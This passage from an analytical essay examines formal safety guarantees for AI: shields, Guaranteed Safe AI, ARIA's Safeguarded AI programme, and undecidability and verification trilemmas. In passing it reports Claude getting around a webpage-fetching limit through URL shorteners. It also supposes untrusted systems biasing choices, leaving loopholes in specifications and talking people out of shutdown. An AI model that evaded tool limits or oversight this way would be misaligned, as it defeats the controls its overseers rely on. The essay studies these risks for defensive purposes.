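Opening the valve sets r to 3, and the shield allows this only at 94 litres or less, so B is at most 100. In each of the next three steps, the level rises by at most 2 and r falls by 1, so B does not rise. After that, the shield keeps the valve open for another step only if the level is at most 98. B therefore never exceeds 100, and neither does the level. An argument like this is called a certificate, and anyone can check it without knowing how the agent makes its choices:

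for all weights w and every tank that fits the model: the level never exceeds 100 litres

Now suppose someone measured the pipe badly and the true inflow can reach 3 litres a step. The agent opens the valve at 94 litres, as the shield allows, and nobody draws water. The level rises to 97, then 100, then 103, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid and the shield worked as designed, but the real tank does not match the model.

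Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game. If the environment does something the model excludes, the shield wins, because it only has to work where the model is right. They consider the need for a model the method's main drawback. Later work, some of it cited in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extends shields to settings with chance events, several agents or unknown dynamics. When a system has to learn the dynamics, the guarantee depends on how well it has learned them.

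### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for far more capable systems. Their framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the tank example, the flow rates are the world model, the rules about overflow and wear are the specification, and the argument about B is the certificate.

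Supporters usually describe a version in which the certificate goes to a gatekeeper. A powerful AI system, which nobody needs to understand or trust, proposes a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the plan take effect only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check one. Lean's kernel can be small for the same reason.

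Unlike ordinary software verification, the framework attempts to prove something about outcomes. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the seL4 proof establishes only S. In Guaranteed Safe AI, the world model formalizes D, the domain assumptions, and the safety specification formalizes R, the requirement. The proof would then cover the step from D and S to R, which the developers of the Warsaw braking system had to make informally, but it would still assume D.

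The framework allows very different degrees of rigour for each part, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank on numbered scales:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
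| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Some useful theorems reach the top level for world models. Lean-zip's round-trip theorem is true in every possible world because it is about a mathematical function. A trained simulator that nobody can read, such as the world model in LeCun's design, is at level 1, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider too weak. For strong guarantees they want a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier reports, after a finite time, how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered, and from level 9 it gives an upper bound on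 the true probability of failure. Designers can also mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of a sensor with a looser model of the people nearby.

The scales rank how much safety a method would provide if it succeeded, so a high level is not evidence that anyone can reach it. They can also overrate a model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand to reach level 4 or 5, but the tank's model was also written by hand and contained a wrong number.

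### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and give a simple formula for taking this into account. If the model fails with probability at most ε in each step, a plan with a perfect proof covering n steps should be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, a plan of ten steps is safe with probability at least 99%, but for a plan of 1,000 steps this lower bound falls to about 37%. The longer plan may be much safer, since not every model error causes harm. But a proof about the model cannot establish ε, so somebody has to supply it. The error rate may also rise once a capable planner starts searching for plans that pass the check. Among many candidates, some will pass only because the model is wrong, just as some plans in LeCun's system would score well only because the critic underestimated their cost.

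The formula seems to favour proofs about short periods, with a new check before each one. But a short check can miss a later danger. Opening the valve at 94 litres is safe for one step even if the inflow is 3, because the level only reaches 97. A one-step check therefore also has to show that a trusted backup could keep the system safe from wherever that step ends.

Another remedy is to monitor the system while it runs. If the model were right, the tank could hold at most 96 litres after the first step, so a reading of 97 reveals the error two steps before the overflow. But the rule about wear would still require the valve to stay open. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a full set of rules for the conditions that the model covers and a smaller core set for everything else. If the tank's core set contained only "never overflow", a backup could close the valve immediately,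 despite the wear.

Designers can also make the model more cautious. If they assume an inflow of up to 4 litres per step, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 88 litres, and the tank is safe at the true rate of 3. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it includes everything that can happen and some things that can't. A more cautious model also makes the shield forbid more actions. If the designers assumed an inflow of up to 34 litres, three steps could add 102, so the valve could never open and the tank would run dry.

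Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for people. The model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof then has to cover every item on the list. This works well for some machines. Suppose that nobody in a factory moves faster than 3 metres a second and that a robot arm takes half a second to stop. If a sensor stops the arm whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres of its working area, nobody can reach the area while the arm is moving, whatever they intend.

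Guaranteed Safe AI works badly for conversation. A person might do almost anything after reading a chatbot's reply. If the world model allows for this, the verifier has to reject every reply, and silence too. If the world model excludes harmful reactions in advance, the proof assumes what it was supposed to establish. Nobody has shown how to build a useful world model between these extremes.

### Has the problem only moved?

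Supporters of formal verification have sometimes promised much more than a safe water tank, including machines that provably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to such claims in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, though he considers verification a valuable part of a mixed approach. He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library with about a million users.

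He first points out that a language model with billions of weights is far too large for current verification tools. That is a good objection to proposals to prove a large model safe directly, but it does not apply to a gatekeeper, which checks the model's plans rather than its weights.

His second objection is harder to answer. To trust a proof in this framework, we must be convinced that the world model matches the world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem. He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

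Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, because an engineer who reads "at most 2 litres" in the tank's model can go and measure the pipe, whereas nobody can look up the corresponding assumption in a trained network. They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. That argument is weaker. An AI system could predict enough for its own plan to succeed without being able to list every harmful side effect, which a safety guarantee would require, and its knowledge might be in a form that people can't audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate.

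Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4%. The comparison supports the use of mathematical models, but civil engineers use them to estimate loads and then add a safety margin, not to prove that a bridge will stand. If supporters promised estimates with margins, their critics would have much less to object to.

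Machines that make DNA to order are the clearest example of the dispute. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, proposed that such machines should work only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since we don't yet know what much of the RNA in our own bodies does.

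The 2024 paper contains an easy and a hard version of the idea. The easy one is a machine that provably cannot make listed pathogens. Because this is a rule about events, engineers could prove it much as they would prove that a computer never sends out a certain file. A stricter machine could make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, which would also stop new pathogens but would delay a lot of legitimate research. In the hard version, an AI "bioengineering agent" verifies for any sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to this version but hardly at all to the easy one.

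Supporters have suggested an intermediate approach that would not require simulating a whole human body. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would overestimate the danger, since it would also exclude some gene therapies designed to enter cells. It would still require reliable predictions of how a great many proteins interact, and it would not cover a sequence that codes for a toxin.

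Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to some supporters' hope that society can rely on verified tools instead of AI agents with goals of their own. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at many tasks, and he points out that a tool is easy to turn into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and connecting the answers to a robot. One reply is to put the gatekeepers into equipment that a dangerous agent would need. Besides DNA synthesisers, Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time. But these controls protect people only if nearly everyone who owns such equipment accepts them.

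### What a perfect simulator would settle

Some of these disagreements are about feasibility and others are about what "harm" means. We can separate them by imagining a perfect simulator that could predict the result of any action in as much detail as we liked.

Many of the disputes would end there. We could use the simulator to find out whether a virus can enter a human cell or whether a tank will overflow. Better methods and more computing can also remove doubts about how much work the proofs take. Critics who predict that none of this will be ready in time may be right, but progress in AI could prove them wrong.

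We could not learn from the simulator which results to forbid. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to leave a secure job and start a business. The simulator predicts that the person will spend three anxious years with little money and then love the work, but that their marriage will end along the way. Whether the advice was harmful depends on how we weigh these outcomes and on whose view counts. Manipulation raises the same difficulty. With a perfect model of a user's psychology, we could predict how each sentence would change the user's mind, but we would still have to decide which changes count as persuasion and which as exploitation.

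Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call harm a vague concept with controversial edge cases, and they discuss ways around it that each have a cost:

- Use a measurable stand-in for harm. A stand-in that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.
- Require that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful. Someone then has to find out what it believes, which is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.
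- Learn the specification from data about human preferences. Most such data fit several different sets of preferences, even in unlimited amounts, just as the CoinRun levels fitted two goals.
- Write a narrower rule that is sufficient for safety, such as a list of permitted DNA sequences. The system then refuses many harmless requests.

The last option is the most convincing, and it explains why the framework looks much better in some fields than in others. Engineers already define safe operation of an electricity grid by limits on voltage and frequency. General conversation has no similar accepted definition of safety, and supporters of the framework mostly agree that it is a poor way to build a safe chatbot.

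Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. Once a plan passes the safety check, the system gains nothing by optimising it further against that check, whereas the planner in LeCun's design always gains by reducing its cost. This reduces some of the pressure behind Goodhart's law. But many plans may pass, and an untrusted AI system can still choose among them for its own purposes. For example, a scheduler for a hospital's medical deliveries could favour one supplier whenever several schedules are safe. Some supporters would therefore require a proof that only one solution meets the specification, so that the system can only give that solution or decline to answer. This would remove its freedom to choose among solutions, but only if the hospital first wrote down everything it cared about, including how to break ties.

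### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas has been in Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme began in 2024 with three parts. One set of teams would develop tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI systems that could use those tools. Other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped these applications would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

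In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second part shortly before the deadline for applications. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop most of the required abilities without ARIA's help, and that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested cancelling the second part immediately.

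Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, confirms that the £18 million moved to the programme's work on tools, which now has a wider scope and a faster schedule. Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser.

ARIA also made cybersecurity the main application, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems but letting the first-round projects finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, in which case a safe way to deploy such systems would have been a real alternative to releasing them. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient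 to powerful AI instead.

ARIA also chose cybersecurity for practical reasons. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly send their signals over the internet, and AI is enabling more people to carry out skilled attacks. Results come faster in software than in physical engineering, and HACMS had already shown that verified software can withstand determined attackers. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections across the open internet.

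These are sensible reasons, and none of them is that modelling the physical world was too hard. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But the change brings the programme closer to what its critics considered realistic. A firewall controls which messages may pass, so its specification can be a rule about events at the machine's boundary, and its environment model can leave out biology and human psychology. It can protect a water company from an attacker, whatever the attacker's goals, but it has no effect on the goals of an AI system that the company installs. For this reason, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

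The earlier ambition depended on persuading AI developers as much as on mathematics, because a gatekeeper protects society from dangerous AI only if the developers of that AI use it. ARIA no longer expects them to agree in time.

### Where the trust goes

Under the new thesis, fleets of AI agents would write software and prove it correct at a scale no human team could match. Ammann writes that in this case "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". As machines find and check more of the proof, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the statement they proved and the model behind it.

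The thesis also applies this to physical systems. If a neural network controls a power grid, nobody is likely to find a formula like B by hand, so Ammann suggests training a second network to serve as the certificate and using a small program to check it. When chance is involved, the certificate can be a function V that is never negative and whose expected value never rises. If V starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every dangerous state, the probability of ever reaching one of those states is at most 1%. As with the tank, the expected value is calculated from the world model, so the 1% bound is only as reliable as that model.

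ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that help people write and audit specifications, for example by looking for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might prompt the tank's designers to check what would happen if the inflow reached 3 litres. That would be very useful, but somebody would still have to measure the pipe. Because no proof can settle a disagreement about values, another part of the programme draws on economics and voting theory to study how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable.

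Ammann lists how much the programme can gain from AI agents as an open question, because this still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A proof checker lets people use proofs from an agent they don't trust. It does not offer the same protection when an agent helps write the specification, and AI-written specifications often have faults. An agent could leave a loophole more easily by omitting a condition from the specification than by attempting a false proof. A method designed to work without trusting AI may therefore still need some trust in AI, unless people read every specification carefully.

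### Results so far

Most of the published progress is in theory and preparation. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists about 20 theory projects, some finished, on subjects such as certificates for random systems and languages for combining different kinds of models. In one of the physical applications, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The team is now working with companies to test possible uses.

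The cybersecurity work is at an earlier stage. The first call for proposals closed on 1 July 2026, and a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the winners will be announced "in the coming months". ARIA has since opened a second, rolling call, worth £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The new approach has not yet produced a verified firewall or anything else that can be judged.

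The rules of the rolling call reflect some lessons from earlier verification projects. Teams must build software that people could use in practice, give machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and state clearly which attackers the proof covers and what it assumes. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system, which can reveal false assumptions that a proof checker cannot detect.

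## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases guarantee very different things, and in one of them, the retraining of Claude, nobody guaranteed anything.

| Case | Property guaranteed | Specification and its author | Main assumption | What enforces it | Left to training or goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | A program cannot change data outside its permissions | A formal description of the kernel, by the seL4 team | The hardware behaves as modelled | The kernel, with a checked proof | What a program does with its permissions |
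| lean-zip | Decompressing a compressed file returns the original | A theorem in Lean, by Claude | Lean's kernel and runtime work | The code, with a checked proof | No trained parts, but files need not shrink |
| ACAS Xu | The network orders a turn when an intruder is close and head-on | One of ten formulas that Katz and colleagues checked | The sensors and the verifier are right | A proof about finished weights | Advice in all other situations |
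| CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot add tool calls to the program | The privileged model's program and the developers' policies | The user's request is trustworthy | The interpreter | The privileged model's own aims |
| Sparse networks | Most weights are zero | A number chosen by OpenAI's researchers | For safety, that people can spot a bad goal | A step that deletes small weights | What the remaining weights compute |
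| Retrained Claude models | None, only better test results | Claude's constitution, by Anthropic | The tests resemble real use | Training | Everything |
| Objective-driven AI | The planner minimises a fixed cost | A cost function that LeCun has only sketched | The world model predicts correctly | The planner | The world model and the critic |
| Scientist AI | Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor | A definition of harm that designers must supply | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training does not favour them | Rules for training, and a guardrail | Whether the predictor learns what "true" means |
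| Guaranteed Safe AI | A plan is safe according to the world model | Safety rules, by experts | The model allows for everything that can happen | A gatekeeper that checks proofs | The choice among safe plans |

seL4, CaMeL and the gatekeeper limit a component from outside, whatever it has learned to want, whereas the guarantee for Scientist AI depends on what training tends to produce. LeCun's design is in between, because it applies a fixed cost to learned predictions.

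The assumptions also differ in how easy they are to check. An engineer can test whether a processor matches its manual, but nobody knows how to measure what share of predictors is dangerous.

### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

These differences suggest a test for any property that an architecture supposedly guarantees:

1. Can we state the property in terms of events that the enforcing mechanism observes?
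2. Does the property hold for every setting of the weights?
3. Does the mechanism control every route to the forbidden event?

Each question would have exposed a problem in an earlier case. The braking computers at Warsaw measured the load on the shock absorbers, not the runway. The ACAS Xu proofs no longer hold once someone retrains the networks. Claude got around a limit on its webpage-fetching tool by using URL shorteners, which the limit did not cover. A particular system may still have a property that fails the test, but the evidence for it then has to come from something other than the architecture.

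Removing network access passes the test on all three questions. The forbidden event is a signal leaving through a network card or a radio, and a machine with neither cannot send one, whatever its weights. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes similar physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach, and compares them to a circuit breaker, which responds to current regardless of the software's goals. The proposal is still only a concept, but a mechanical stop on a robot arm would pass the test for the same reason that removing network access does.

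Bounded sensitivity to input passes too, if designers count the whole path from the world to the answer. A Lipschitz bound is about distances between numbers, which the network's layers process directly, and designers can make it hold for all weights. But if a camera's software sharpens each picture in a way that can triple the distance between two images, a network with L = 1 becomes part of a system whose constant may be 3, and the certified radius for the original picture falls to a third. Loops can increase differences even more. If an agent feeds the output of a network with L = 2 back in as its next input, a small difference can double at every step and can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large after ten steps.

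Honesty fails on every question. Roughly, an honest system asserts only what it believes, and a filter on its output cannot observe beliefs. Which internal pattern counts as a belief, if any does, depends on the weights. A system can also mislead without asserting anything false, for example by mentioning only the good reviews of a supplier it prefers. Designers can guarantee something narrower. If ordinary code copies the price on an order form from a database, the two will match whatever the model has learned. But the model can still recommend the wrong product in the accompanying text.

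Architecture can guarantee only part of an agent's acceptance of correction. "The power goes off when someone presses the button" is a rule about events, and a switch wired outside the computer enforces it whatever the agent's weights are. This stops the agent only if no copy is running elsewhere, so the switch also relies on control of the network. People also want the agent not to talk them out of pressing the button, but persuasion uses the same channel as ordinary advice, so blocking that channel would block both. Nayebi's theorems cover this kind of motive, but they assume that the agent has the right objective, and a trained agent's objective depends on its weights.

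### No program can check every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. AI designers therefore cannot build an arbitrary program and rely on a universal checker to determine afterwards whether it is safe.

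The proof idea is short. Suppose someone had written a checker V that always determines whether a program will ever send out a secret file. An opponent could then write a program that contains a copy of V and works as follows:

- Run V on this program's own code.
- If V answers "it never sends the file", send the file.
- If V answers "it sends the file", stop without sending anything.

V is wrong about this program whichever answer it gives, so no such V can exist. (A standard result shows that a program can always obtain its own code.) Alan Turing used the same trick in 1936 to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

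The theorem is about what programs do, not how their code looks. Searching a program's text for a network command is easy. It is also much weaker than the theorem may seem, because of what it quantifies over:

impossible: one checker V that is right about every program M

possible: a proof that this particular program M has the property

The seL4 team needed a proof about only one kernel, which it had designed with verification in mind, so it didn't need a checker for all kernels. A gatekeeper can likewise reject the opponent's program because it comes without a proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports this approach. It argues from information theory that any fixed verifier must fail to verify some compliant cases once they are complex enough, and recommends attaching a certificate to each case instead.

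### Building the property in

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops this reply for AI. It proposes starting from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it, so that everything built from them has it too. Infinitely many systems can be built this way. Dijkstra built programs in much the same way. The paper concludes that alignment should come from the architecture, not from corrections to a finished model.

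Their simplest construction is a filter. Let M be a model that always finishes, and let J be a judge, a function that accepts or rejects an output for a given input i. The system returns

M(i) if J accepts it, and otherwise a default output that J accepts

Every output then satisfies J for any weights, so the proof takes one line. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a suitable J, and they call defining it the main practical difficulty. One of their examples is a filter that keeps a network's confidence between 0 and 1, which does not make the confidence accurate. They also point out that the same method can produce a provably misaligned system.

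M has to finish because J cannot judge an output that never arrives. Ordinary feed-forward networks always finish, but an agent that calls a language model in a loop may run forever, and a judge that checks single outputs does not cover what the agent does over many steps. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. A counter in the surrounding code can enforce this whatever the model's weights are. They also suggest a utility function with a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward, but that works only if the agent pursues that utility.

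If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, every property of its outputs is decidable in principle, because one could test every possible input. This is usually infeasible in practice. For example, one ACAS Xu network takes five 32-bit numbers, so it has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸.

Guaranteeing that a system halts is not enough to make its alignment decidable if inputs can be of any length. For example, a program could take a number k, run some other program for k steps, and output 1 if that program has stopped and 0 otherwise. It always halts, but finding out whether it ever outputs 1 would require solving the halting problem. The paper's title therefore overstates what halting alone can guarantee. Melo and colleagues also state that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

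Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that an exhaustive check covers only one finite machine. Deciding whether a property holds for finite machines of every size is again undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The paper also uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can determine whether a self-rewriting system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a narrow AI, one whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate.

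That conclusion is too strong. seL4's integrity theorem holds for any program in a partition, including one that rewrites itself. By the paper's own account, its theorem may not apply if designers restrict a system to a fixed set of permitted changes, which would reduce the system's ability to improve itself. The paper's theorem does rule out an automatic check that works for every possible change. An AI that redesigned itself would have to supply a proof with each new version and give up any improvement that it could not prove safe.

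### Sound, complete and tractable

Even when a check is possible in principle, it may take too long. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system, for example with the square of the number of weights and not exponentially.

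Any two are possible together. A procedure that certifies everything, for instance, is complete and very fast.

Agarwal argues in part that verification is too hard. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists, because it would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. For architectures that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a method that is both sound and complete.

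Agarwal also argues from the limits of a verifier's evidence, using a system with a single adjustable number θ. The system accepts an input x between 0 and 1 if x > θ, and it counts as aligned if it accepts at least 95% of inputs, which means θ ≤ 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both. To be sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one. More tests can narrow the range of θ where this happens but never eliminate it.

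This second argument assumes that the verifier can only try inputs. A verifier that reads the weights would find that θ is 0.04 and certify the system at once. Agarwal's experiment used interval arithmetic, which covers infinitely many inputs in one pass. On a network with 32 hidden units, it certified a box covering 49% of the region where the property was supposed to hold, but it could not certify the whole region. Agarwal treats this as a loss of completeness, but the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have been false in part of the region. In that case, the verifier was right not to certify all of it.

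The argument from limited evidence therefore limits testing but not proof. The trilemma does not depend on that argument, because if a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable, no procedure has all three properties.

The argument from hardness is also limited, because it concerns the worst cases and designers don't have to build those. Current verifiers can settle the whole ACAS Xu benchmark, for example. Großmann (2026) acknowledges that the argument concerns worst cases in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, while using it to argue against general guarantees. Agarwal also accepts that current language models, with their fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, are not strictly capable of every computation, so only the NP-completeness result applies to them. Gumbau Mezquita, who derives the same trilemma for finite machines, compares the remaining difficulty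 to chess, which has a finite number of positions but far too many to examine.

Both of Agarwal's arguments also assume that somebody has already defined alignment mathematically. Even a fast, perfect verifier would leave that work undone.

Engineers who need a guarantee usually keep soundness and tractability and give up completeness. Interval arithmetic, for example, could not prove the bound of 0.6 for the two-unit network, although the bound was true. Shields and lists of approved actions can similarly block harmless actions. As a result, some safe systems and actions go unused until there is a better proof. Exact verifiers such as Reluplex are meant to be sound and complete but can take days.

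Benchmarks and red-team exercises lack soundness. Agarwal counts them as complete, but only relative to their own scores, because a well-behaved model can also fail a benchmark. One of his examples is OpenAI's 2023 statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. The statement accurately reported results on OpenAI's test set but put no limit on what GPT-4 would do outside that set.

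### Can a fixed specification capture human values?

A better verifier would not help if the specification were bound to become wrong. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this will happen to any fixed specification of human values as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three ideas:

- David Hume held that facts alone cannot establish what ought to happen. Someone who prefers one of two answers may be expressing a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the recorded preference looks the same in each case.
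- Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality can conflict without any common scale for comparing them. If so, no single score can rank all outcomes correctly.
- AI systems change the world for which people wrote the specification, and words in it can acquire new meanings. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem.

Suppose an assistant must get its users' consent before doing anything important. After months of friendly help, the users approve whatever it suggests. The assistant still has their explicit consent, but they may no longer be exercising the independent judgement the rule was meant to protect.

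Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. A system can keep several objectives without ranking them, which respects Berlin's point, but it still has to choose one action, and that choice implies a ranking. Developers can retrain the system on new preferences, but the new data raise Hume's problem again, and the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri sees the trap as this "closure", the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs.

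Young reaches a similar conclusion with information theory. Let O be whether an action is really harmful and S what the specification implies about it. Write H(O) for the total uncertainty about O and I(O; S) for the part that the specification removes. Young's claim is that for any ambiguous concept,

I(O; S) < H(O)

This nearly restates the premise that the specification leaves some cases open. The gap may also be small. If half of all actions were harmful and a rule classified 99% of harmful and harmless actions alike correctly, it would remove about 92% of the uncertainty about whether an action is harmful. The formula also doesn't distinguish between failing to prevent an insult and failing to prevent an epidemic.

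### Rules against severe harms

That distinction is the basis of the best reply to Spizzirri. A rule does not have to describe severe harms exactly in order to prevent them. It only has to satisfy

severe harms ⊆ forbidden events

so it may forbid far more than necessary. A DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences follows such a rule, and its designers don't need a complete theory of harm.

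Much of Spizzirri's argument has little force against such a rule. Hume's gap is a problem for systems that infer values from behaviour, whereas here people state what they forbid. Berlin's conflicts also matter less, because people who disagree about liberty and equality can agree that nobody should release smallpox. Spizzirri accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring.

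Even a short list of prohibitions needs maintenance because the world changes. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on similar binding. Someone would then have to notice this and withdraw approval.

General-purpose agents are harder to cover, because the synthesiser's rule works only if every order has to go through the machine. An agent that can talk to people might cause equally severe harm by persuading several of them to take steps that are each harmless alone. No single event would break the rule, and a rule broad enough to forbid every step would forbid most conversation. Großmann adds that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. Rules against severe harms may therefore be enough for laboratory equipment or a power grid, but a general agent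 would also need good judgement about everything its rules permit.

Spizzirri's alternative is an "open" specification, in which a system's values keep developing through its dealings with people. Spizzirri concedes that verifying such a system would be at least as hard as verifying a fixed specification, and no one knows whether one can be built. It would also be hard to say what a proof about its values should establish. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, any system would meet a safety criterion that changed to match whatever the system did.

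Designers could still put fixed rules around such a system. The DNA synthesiser would reject an unapproved order from an agent no matter how much the agent's values had changed since its last order.
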